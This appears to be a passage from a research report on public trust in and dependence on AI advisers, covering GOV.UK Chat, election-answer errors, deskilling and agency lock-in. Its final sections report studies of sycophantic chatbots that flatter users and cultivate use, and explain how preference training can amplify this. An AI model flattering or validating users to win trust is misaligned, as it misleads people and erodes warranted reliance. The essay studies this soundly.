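The chatbot did better when asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. It gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, said other factors might still require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax without one. The testers called the answer comprehensive.

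The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found GOV.UK Chat less accurate overall than the official figure of 90%, though it says that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. A few hand-picked questions cannot refute the official figure, but they are a reason for caution, because tax is one of the subjects people ask GOV.UK Chat about most and the testers chose common questions.

### Are usefulness ratings evidence of warranted trust?

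The agency reports that 73% of surveyed app users found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages apparently come from only 45 responses, which is the survey size listed for the app pilot and fits the first figure (33 out of 45 is 73%). Even if the respondents were typical of all users, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. Since 641 people had access and so few apparently responded, the respondents may not have been typical.

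A larger survey would have the same basic weakness, because people rate an answer before they know how it turned out. The woman with the house would probably call the answer she got very useful, because it was quick, clear and exactly what she hoped to hear.

The agency's other results also suggest that ratings don't follow accuracy closely. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of 157 people surveyed found the responses useful in a 2023 experiment with an early prototype. At that time the agency judged the answers not accurate enough for GOV.UK. Accuracy has since improved a great deal, but the usefulness rating has risen by only a few points. The samples are too small and too different to show that usefulness stayed flat, but it would have been hard to detect the improvement in accuracy from these ratings.

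Speed had a clearer effect. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers. A faster answer isn't more likely to be right, and the agency says it currently has to trade speed against accuracy. People may reasonably enjoy a quick reply without trusting it any more than a slow one. But if satisfaction can rise without accuracy improving, a high satisfaction score is not much evidence that users' trust is warranted.

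Usefulness ratings and user numbers are both weak evidence that people's trust in an AI adviser is warranted. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, note that convenience or a lack of alternatives can also explain use. Usefulness ratings can still help show whether people save time. GOV.UK Chat, for example, saved some pilot users a phone call, which is a benefit if the answer was right.

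### How readily people act on a chatbot's advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial to study what people did after a conversation with an AI model (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

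Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The control group's figure indicates how often people report following a chatbot's suggestions even when they did not come for help with a problem.

The researchers had told participants that the advice came from an AI system and that they should treat it with caution, but most followed the advice anyway. Everyone got this warning, so the trial can't show whether it made people more careful. Participants followed the advice slightly more often when the model had their personal details (77.7% against 73.6%). If governments connect chatbots to citizens' records, the chatbots might give better answers, but people might also find their mistakes more convincing.

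Participants were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. The evidence for that is limited, because an AI grader estimated the stakes from the transcripts, and following high-stakes advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad. High stakes do justify more checking, as the earlier formula implies, but the trial did not measure whether anyone checked.

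The trial also did not measure whether following the advice was right. Questions about careers and relationships seldom have a correct answer, so the 75% figure is not a rate of overreliance. Following the advice did not seem to do much good or harm, since after two to three weeks the people who had discussed problems were no better or worse off in well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. People also reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered it or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial is good evidence that one conversation with a chatbot can influence what many people say they do, but it doesn't show how often they would follow a wrong answer about tax.

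Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had applied for US food benefits (SNAP) and been rejected at least once. The interviewees read a simulated rejection letter and put questions to a prototype that used GPT-4o and a SNAP policy manual. Although the researchers stressed that the prototype could give wrong information, five of the ten accepted its answers without further checking.

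Others wanted to confirm what they had read. One said they would look for the website and call the SNAP office "just to double-check", but also that they would "definitely use the chatbot" because it would spare them an hour on hold. Both reactions are sensible, but calling to check would mean spending that hour on hold. Because the office is so hard to reach, the chatbot appeals to these applicants, but its answers take them a long time to check.

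People may still prefer officials to AI after a bad experience with one. One interviewee said that a caseworker had lied in their file about how much they earned. This person expected an AI system to be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because they valued the caseworkers' experience. People also differed over official branding. One found a government web address reassuring, while another would have been more comfortable with a chatbot from a university or a local food bank.

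Some of the doubts could lead to underreliance. One applicant worried that an AI system might still be using the rules from 2022. That is a fair concern about some chatbots, but it could also lead people to reject a correct answer from one that has the current manual. Jo and colleagues cite research showing that many people who qualify for SNAP wrongly believe they don't. If they disbelieve a chatbot that correctly suggests they apply, they go without the money.

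Ten interviews can show that these reactions exist but not how common they are. Nine of the ten interviewees had a degree, and the group rated their digital skills highly on average. They also described what they would do, with no real claim at stake.

### Wrong answers about voting

Many people ask commercial chatbots about the state, and voting questions are a demanding test because deadlines are fixed. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven AI products that used questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was realistic. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a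 deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

The average again hid large differences between chatbots. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, according to an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. GOV.UK Chat also runs on Claude models, but a service's answers also depend on its source material and safeguards, so the name of the model is not much of a guide to how well a particular service will answer.

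Voters who asked voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12% could meaningfully mislead someone, about twice the figure from the other test. However, ISD appears to have counted every inaccurate or outdated response as potentially misleading, while the other researchers counted fewer than half of theirs. Some errors were serious by any standard, such as two responses from Meta's Muse Spark that put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

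Both tests checked only the answers, so they can't show how many people missed a vote. Someone who saw the wrong date might well have heard the right one from a neighbour or the television news, but a person giving away a house gets no such reminders.

### How many people check

There is very little evidence on how often citizens check answers from a live government chatbot. GOV.UK Chat reminds people that AI can make mistakes and links to its sources. According to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), one of the chatbot's three introductory screens encourages people to use the links. But the agency's accounts of the pilots, the launch and the app's design don't report how many people open them, or whether they do so more often when the answer is wrong.

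Its researchers saw people in early tests follow the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and later users said they liked having them. But people can like having links without opening them, and someone who opens one may be going to the page to apply rather than to check the answer.

The gap matters because the harm depends as much on whether people check the answers as on how accurate the answers are. At 90% accuracy, the 15,000 questions from the first seven weeks could have produced as many as 1,500 inaccurate answers. Nothing published about the launch shows whether people caught most of those or hardly any. In the other evidence, ten interviewees said what they would do, and trial participants said what they had done about personal problems. Neither can replace observing what people do with an answer about their own tax or benefits.

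### Who pays when the answer is wrong

In Britain, a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty. The consumer organisation Which? explains that wrong advice from HMRC binds the authority only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the person did, and whether they would be worse off.

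In the MFK Underwriting case of 1990, an English court held that taxpayers could hold the tax authority to a statement only if it was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The court also expected taxpayers seeking such an assurance to disclose all the relevant facts. A chatbot user would struggle to meet either condition, because the answer comes with advice to check it and the user may have left out relevant facts, for example by mentioning a £33,000 pension but not their part-time wages.

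American law can be even stricter. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond, also from 1990, a retired Navy welder had asked a government office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an out-of-date rule, he relied on it, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the government can pay public money only as Congress has authorised. The same reasoning would make it hard to claim a federal benefit based on a wrong answer from America.gov.

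Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to get a British taxpayer out of a penalty, because the app carries repeated warnings to check its answers. Yet the government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and presented the chatbot as a way to avoid searching through thousands of pages. Citizens who rely on that promise save time but bear the legal risk. If they check the answers as warned, they have to read some of the pages the chatbot was meant to spare them.

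She may also find it hard to prove what the chatbot told her. The app keeps conversations for 90 days, and a tax problem can easily take longer to surface. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group sensibly advises people to take screenshots, but a screenshot of the answer may well include the advice to check it.

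## How convenience and habit turn use into dependence

A taxpayer penalized because of a chatbot's mistake will probably check its next answer. Most people who use an AI adviser never get such a clear warning, and they may keep using it for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, such as convenience and habit. Over time, these can leave a person or an agency unable to manage without it.

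### Ease, habit, lost skill and lost alternatives

Suppose four caseworkers ask a chatbot whenever a client asks about deductions. Alice does it because it is quicker than opening the manual. Beth started for the same reason but now does it without thinking. Chloe has used the chatbot for so long that she can no longer work out the answer from the manual. Dina would rather use the manual, but her agency stopped updating it last year. The chatbot's log looks the same for all four, and their behavior would differ from one another's only if something changed.

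| Why she uses the chatbot | If she learns that it has got worse | If the agency withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: it is the easiest option | Stops when the mistakes outweigh the time saved | Works more slowly |
| Beth: habit | May go on asking it anyway | Works more slowly, after some false starts |
| Chloe: lost skill | Wants to stop but does worse without it | Makes more mistakes |
| Dina: no alternative | Has to go on using it | Cannot answer reliably |

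Only Chloe and Dina are dependent on the chatbot, because they can no longer do the task acceptably without it. But Alice's preference may become a habit like Beth's, and Beth may lose her skill because she no longer practises. If managers see that everybody uses the chatbot, they may stop paying for the manual. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### How a habit forms

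Psychologists define a habit as a learned tendency to respond automatically to a particular cue. According to the review *Pro-environmental habits*, people acquire habits by repeating a behaviour in a stable setting. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* explains that, as they do so, they learn which action brings the result they want and also form a direct link between the setting and the action. For Beth, the cue is a client's question, the action is typing it into the chatbot, and the reward is an answer within seconds, which she gets whether or not it is right.

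Whether an action becomes a habit may depend more on how pleasant it feels than on how useful people think it is. *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation*, which tracked people trying to take vitamin C regularly, found that pleasure and intrinsic motivation strengthened the effect of repetition on habit, but belief in the vitamin's benefits did not. If the same is true of software, an assistant that is enjoyable to use could become a habit faster than a more accurate but tedious one.

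Researchers distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with an experiment called outcome devaluation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic version:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food. Some get moderate training and others get much more.
2. The researchers make the food undesirable to half of the rats, by letting them eat their fill of it or by making them associate it with illness. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food.
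3. All the rats get another chance to press the lever, but no food comes out. They therefore cannot learn anything new about the food during the test, and have to act on what they already know.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers, so their pressing is goal-directed. After extensive training, they keep pressing even when they no longer want the food, which is a sign of habit. A more recent study, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, tested each mouse twice, once after it had filled up on the flavour it had worked for and once after it had filled up on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, which fullness alone could not explain because they were full in both tests.

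This effect is harder to produce in people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* cites successful human experiments, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can also mistake a sensible choice for habit. If they don't make the outcome undesirable enough, people will still have good reason to pursue it.

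A well-known study of cinema-goers has a similar problem. People who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who rarely ate it there stopped. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that the regulars may simply have felt that a film was incomplete without popcorn, in which case even stale popcorn served their purpose.

The same doubt would apply to Beth. Suppose her manager tells her that the chatbot has the wrong rules on medical costs, and she asks it about those rules again the next day. She may be acting from habit. But she may not believe her manager, or she may mainly want something to tell the client straight away, which she can still get from the chatbot. Heavy use of a bad adviser is therefore not enough to show that people use it from habit.

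### How checking fades

Habits and checking are connected through attention. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* argues that an action gets less attention and is more likely to become a habit once its reward is easy to predict. A surprising reward or a change of setting can make the behaviour goal-directed again. An AI adviser that always gives a plausible answer rarely surprises its users, especially those who have stopped looking for mistakes.

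Reliance can grow in a loop. If an adviser's early answers turn out to be right, the user checks fewer of the later ones. She therefore notices fewer errors, trusts the adviser more and checks even less.

Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot 20 questions a week, and 90% of its answers are right. At first she checks ten of the answers each week, and her checks always find an error if there is one. She has about a 35% chance of finding no errors in a week. After a week when she finds none, she cuts down to five checks, which raises that chance to 59%. Soon she checks only one answer a week and finds no errors in nine weeks out of ten, even though the chatbot is no more accurate than when she started.

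She now checks 5% of the chatbot's answers. Over 200 answers, the chatbot makes about 20 mistakes, but she checks only ten answers and finds about one mistake. If she remembers this as one bad answer in 200, she will think the chatbot is 99.5% accurate. She should divide by the ten answers she checked, which gives the correct figure of 90%. Even so, ten checks are too few to be much of a guide, because about a third of caseworkers in her position would find no mistakes.

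She would also be slow to notice if the chatbot got worse. If its accuracy fell to 80% while she was still making ten checks a week, she would have only about an 11% chance of finding no errors in a week. With one check a week, she would have a 41% chance of finding none in a month.

This caseworker checks answers at random, but real users probably check the ones that look odd. They would find more mistakes for the same effort, but they would miss those that look normal. The loop does no harm if the adviser really is 99.5% accurate, because checking less is then sensible. But a person in the loop has trouble telling whether the adviser is that accurate or she is checking too little to notice its mistakes.

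### Four days without a language model

People's reliance on a tool is easier to see when they have to work without it. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a software developer and an English teacher. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they wanted to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

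Most of the difficulties participants described were matters of convenience. They found ordinary web searches laborious, misjudged how long tasks would take, and put some off until the study was over. One compared the experience to living without a dishwasher. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to a professor decided the emails didn't have to be perfect.

Participants were also reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden. Some who did ask found people more helpful than the models. A public office could lose this kind of help without anyone deciding to end it, if new staff take their questions to a chatbot and older colleagues lose the habit of answering them.

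All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. The developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". Another participant had never done a certain coding task without ChatGPT and did not think she could, so she had never acquired the skill in the first place. This matters to an agency because an experienced official who has lost a skill may need only some practice to recover it, while someone who learned the job with an AI adviser would have to start from the beginning.

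Oh and colleagues interpret the participants' difficulties as signs that people had arranged their work around a tool they expected to be available, as they might with any infrastructure. They warn against reading the difficulties as personal failings or loss of skill. This seems right for the delays and the clumsy searches, but is less convincing for the developer who couldn't find bugs. The study cannot settle whether participants had lost skill, because nobody tested their skills before they began using the models or during the four days. The researchers had also chosen people who used the models heavily, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary users.

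### What dependence scales measure

Researchers more often study dependence with questionnaires. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) review several in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*. Most borrow from research on addiction and ask about symptoms such as preoccupation, loss of control and distress when the tool is unavailable. These questions help identify compulsive use, but a scale that gives a single score can rate someone who uses a chatbot heavily to save time the same as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

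The LLM-D12, a scale tested by Tran and colleagues, measures two kinds of dependence on language models, with six questions for each. The "instrumental" questions cover tasks and decisions, such as whether people feel less confident deciding without the model. The "relationship" questions cover, for example, whether people treat the model as a companion. Answers from 386 people in Spain supported the division. People who scored higher on either part also tended to consider their model more trustworthy, but the study did not test whether the models were trustworthy.

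Two other studies from 2026 suggest that people's scores on dependence scales can differ a good deal from how dependent they say they are. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. But these 74 tended to disagree with the statements on existing dependence scales, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots".

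These young adults associated dependence with turning to a chatbot constantly, using it to save effort, and handing over learning or decisions. Some also felt that their abilities were fading, including a programmer who noticed this after moving from writing code to reviewing what a chatbot had written. A person can depend on a chatbot in these ways without any of the distress that an addiction scale measures.

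De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software engineers in 17 countries for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*. On most of the questions about addiction-like behaviour, including whether they felt restless without a language model, more than half answered "often" or "very often". When asked to imagine arriving at work and finding the tools gone, 45 described slower or harder work, 35 expected little or no effect, and very few mentioned any emotional reaction. De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the engineers' use was habitual rather than compulsive, but they had not validated their questionnaire, and the engineers were only guessing how they would cope.

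Both studies and the scales rely on self-reports. None of them measures whether a person could still do the task without the adviser, or how often the adviser is right. An agency that gave its staff the LLM-D12 would learn something about their confidence but very little about whether it could safely switch off the chatbot.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that using AI can make professionals worse at working without it comes from medicine. Doctors perform colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done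 without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

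However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent on the examination, which can greatly affect what they find.

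Another result from the study supports her caution. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%. The AI may have failed to make up for the doctors' decline, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference could be chance.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

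| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change in either direction.

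Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which would mean that they were paying less attention more than that they had lost ability. The Norwegian trial also ignored the smallest growths, and the Polish study found no change in how often doctors detected advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

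*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it and found only the Polish study. That is a thin basis for predictions about benefits offices, especially since finding a growth on a screen is very different from applying eligibility rules. A caseworker's knowledge can also go out of date because the rules change. If she stopped reading the manual two years ago, she might still be good at interpreting rules but no longer know which ones apply, and she would need to relearn them.

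### Agencies that cannot go back

An agency can become dependent on an AI adviser even if its staff keep their skills and never trust it. Suppose the agency has 40 caseworkers who each complete ten cases a day, 400 in all. With an adviser, each can complete 16, so 25 caseworkers are enough. Over three years, 15 people leave and the agency doesn't replace them. If the adviser then fails, the remaining 25 can complete only 250 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 150 a day.

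The agency cannot quickly undo this. Chen and colleagues observe that skilled caseworkers are expensive to train and hard to keep because the job is difficult. The agency would have to find 15 of them, and it has probably spent the money it saved on other things. US states may find such savings particularly tempting once they have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits.

When the specialist who used to settle difficult questions retires, her managers may see no need to replace her because staff now ask the chatbot. The agency then has nobody who can write reliable test questions for the chatbot, so it can no longer find out whether the chatbot is any good. This is worse than a staff shortage because a growing number of wrong answers may be less obvious than a growing backlog.

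Suppliers can also be hard to replace. If the company that runs the adviser holds the test questions, the record of corrections and the connections to the case files, the agency would have to rebuild them to switch to a competitor. It might then accept a price rise or a decline in quality that it would have refused at the start. Open-source software reduces this problem because another company can take it over, but someone at the agency still has to understand the system well enough to manage the change.

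Citizens can also lose their alternatives. If a chatbot takes over many of the simple calls to a helpline, the agency may cut the helpline's staff. Waiting times rise, more people give up and use the chatbot, and the drop in calls seems to justify another cut. The agency could eventually report that nearly everybody chooses the chatbot, although some of them, like the food benefit applicant, would be choosing it over an hour on hold.

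Everyone might then rely on a system without trusting it, much as clerks in Polish job centres went along with a computer profile that many of the centres called useless.

### A chatbot that caseworkers neglected

People do not always grow more reliant on an AI adviser. In the 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, caseworkers' use of the benefits chatbot fell over time, although a related experiment had found that correct suggestions greatly improved caseworkers' accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation, reports that use tended to decline without a sustained effort to keep caseworkers engaged.

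Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some likely reasons for the decline, though it does not measure how much each contributed. Some caseworkers needed to check benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer or wanted local information it didn't have, such as the address of a nearby shelter. Some feared that its rules were out of date and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. Others went straight to each programme's official website out of habit.

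Habit can therefore keep people using an old tool and stop them from depending on a new one, as the theory would predict. Caseworkers who used the chatbot sent it about one prompt a week on average, which is not much repetition, while they may have been visiting the official sites for years. But the older habit would have cost clients money if the chatbot gave better answers than a hurried search of the websites.

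Some staff were keener on the chatbot than the averages suggest. Chen and colleagues found "super users" at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging them and colleagues helped one another. Use was higher at sites that dealt with clients quickly than at those that worked with them for a long time. When asked whether they would recommend the chatbot, 40% of respondents counted as "promoters". The overall score, the share of promoters minus the share of critics, was 11, so about 29% were critics.

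The pilot is good evidence that an easily available chatbot does not automatically become a habit or a necessity. It is weaker evidence about what happens after several years, or in an agency that builds the adviser into every case. The Los Angeles caseworkers could ignore the chatbot because they still had the websites, their own knowledge and enough time to use them.

### Spectacles and calculators

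Trust in a tool can be warranted even when the user depends on it. A short-sighted driver needs her glasses to drive acceptably, but her trust in them is warranted because she would soon notice if the lenses were wrong. Many accountants depend on a calculator or a spreadsheet. They can trust a calculator's arithmetic because it has been right in a great many cases where someone would have noticed a mistake.

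Trust can also be unwarranted without any dependence. An experienced tax officer might follow an AI assistant out of habit, without ever checking its accuracy, even though she could do all the work herself. If the assistant got worse, she would pass on its mistakes until somebody told her, but she could then return to her old methods the same day. An agency that had closed its helpline and let its specialists go could not switch back that quickly.

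A benefits chatbot's mistakes are hard to notice, especially for a caseworker who has forgotten the rules. Her dependence on it could still be reasonable if the agency kept enough expertise to test the chatbot regularly and had a workable plan for when it failed.

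## When the system itself produces the trust

Suppose an agency tests two versions of a benefits chatbot. Both give the same answers, 90% of them correct, but one also tells caseworkers that they have asked an excellent question or understood the rules perfectly. After a year, caseworkers use the flattering version twice as often as the other, and some have forgotten the rules for lack of practice. Their dependence is cultivated, meaning that a feature of the system produced it by raising trust or use without improving accuracy.

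Cultivated dependence differs from other dependence only in its cause. A caseworker may forget the rules because audits keep showing that the chatbot is reliable. She is just as stuck without it as a caseworker whose dependence was cultivated, but her trust came from the chatbot's accuracy. A feature that cultivates dependence also isn't necessarily bad. A faster chatbot might attract more use without being more accurate, but the time it saves is still a benefit.

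### Design, training and purchasing

A designer can deliberately encourage dependence. If an agency pays a supplier for each conversation, the supplier has a reason to make the chatbot end every answer with an offer of more help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts on a Reddit forum and found that some ChatGPT users saw closing lines like "Would you like me to..." as an attempt to keep them engaged. These users were guessing, and the lines may have a more innocent purpose.

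Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a "reward model" to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may become sycophantic, agreeing with, flattering or validating users too much.

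Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In their model, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*βr*), then scales the results to add up to 100%. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a client wrongly believes that she can't deduct the cost of medical transport, and the original model agrees with her 20% of the time. If training gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0, and *β* is 1, the weight on agreement rises from 0.20 to 0.54 while the weight on correction stays at 0.80. The trained model therefore agrees about 40% of the time. If *β* is 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. Reversing the scores with *β* at 1 reduces agreement to about 8%.

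Training on approval therefore makes a model more sycophantic only if agreeing answers tend to score better than corrections when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues found that this difference in scores was common in their experiments. They also cite a report that blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback for making a public AI system worse.

An agency can also encourage dependence through how it chooses a system. If it buys the chatbot users like best and keeps the updates that most increase repeat use, it may end up with a more agreeable system than if it had chosen for accuracy, even if no designer wanted that. None of these routes to dependence requires the system to have intentions.

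### Experiments with flattering advisers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on whether people trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving version of GPT-4o.

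After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving version rated it 8% higher on capability and 9% higher on integrity than the other group rated the disapproving version. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The differences in trust were modest, a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7, but they came from a single conversation. People who talked to the approving version also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

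The live experiment compared two extremes. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from dislike of a chatbot that condemned users whatever they had done. The first two experiments are better evidence that people can trust a worse adviser more, because their critical replies matched what most people thought of the dispute.

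Participants had trouble recognising flattery. *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's account of the research, reports that they rated the flattering and non-flattering AI as equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language. In the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower if a label led them to think an AI had written it, but flattery influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

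The paper's title refers to dependence, but the experiments measured people's trust and what they intended to do. Neither measure shows that people could no longer manage without the AI.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed some people for longer in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their five studies, with 3,075 participants in total, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, which avoids the problem of using a condemning chatbot as the comparison.

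In the first study, people especially wanted understanding and recognition from friends and family, but valued practical information about equally from them and from AI. In the second, participants felt better understood and more appreciated by the flattering AI than by the neutral one, but didn't find it significantly more informative. In the third, people who had just talked to the flattering AI expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort, and felt less need to talk the problem through further.

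The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group had none. By the end, those with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the AI and to ask people was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people.

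In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to choose their AI because its advice was useful.

These results are stronger evidence that flattery increases people's use of a chatbot than that it increases their trust in it. Someone may return to a flattering chatbot because they enjoy its company, without thinking that it is often right. That would do little harm if they wanted only company, but participants who had talked to the flattering AI were also more willing to do what it suggested.

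### Reliance in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people become dependent in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", which they define as a person's beliefs becoming less accurate, or their judgements and actions departing from their own values.

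One AI model filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. The researchers could seldom tell what happened to the user afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm.

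Severe reliance meant a person seemed unable to function without the AI, as in "I can't get through my day without you". According to Anthropic's summary of the study, this occurred in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, which would be around 600 of the 1.5 million. Moderate reliance, which includes distress when the AI is unavailable, was several times as common.

These figures do not show what share of people are dependent. Heavy users have more conversations and so count more often, while others may depend on a chatbot without mentioning it. If a caseworker had forgotten the deduction rules, or an agency had no specialists left, staff would ask another question about deductions and nothing in the conversation would look unusual.

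Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. But it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. (These comparisons concern the potential for disempowerment, and the study doesn't report a separate approval rate for severe reliance.)

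People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the pattern makes sense, because users can mark down a misleading answer only if they notice that it misled them.

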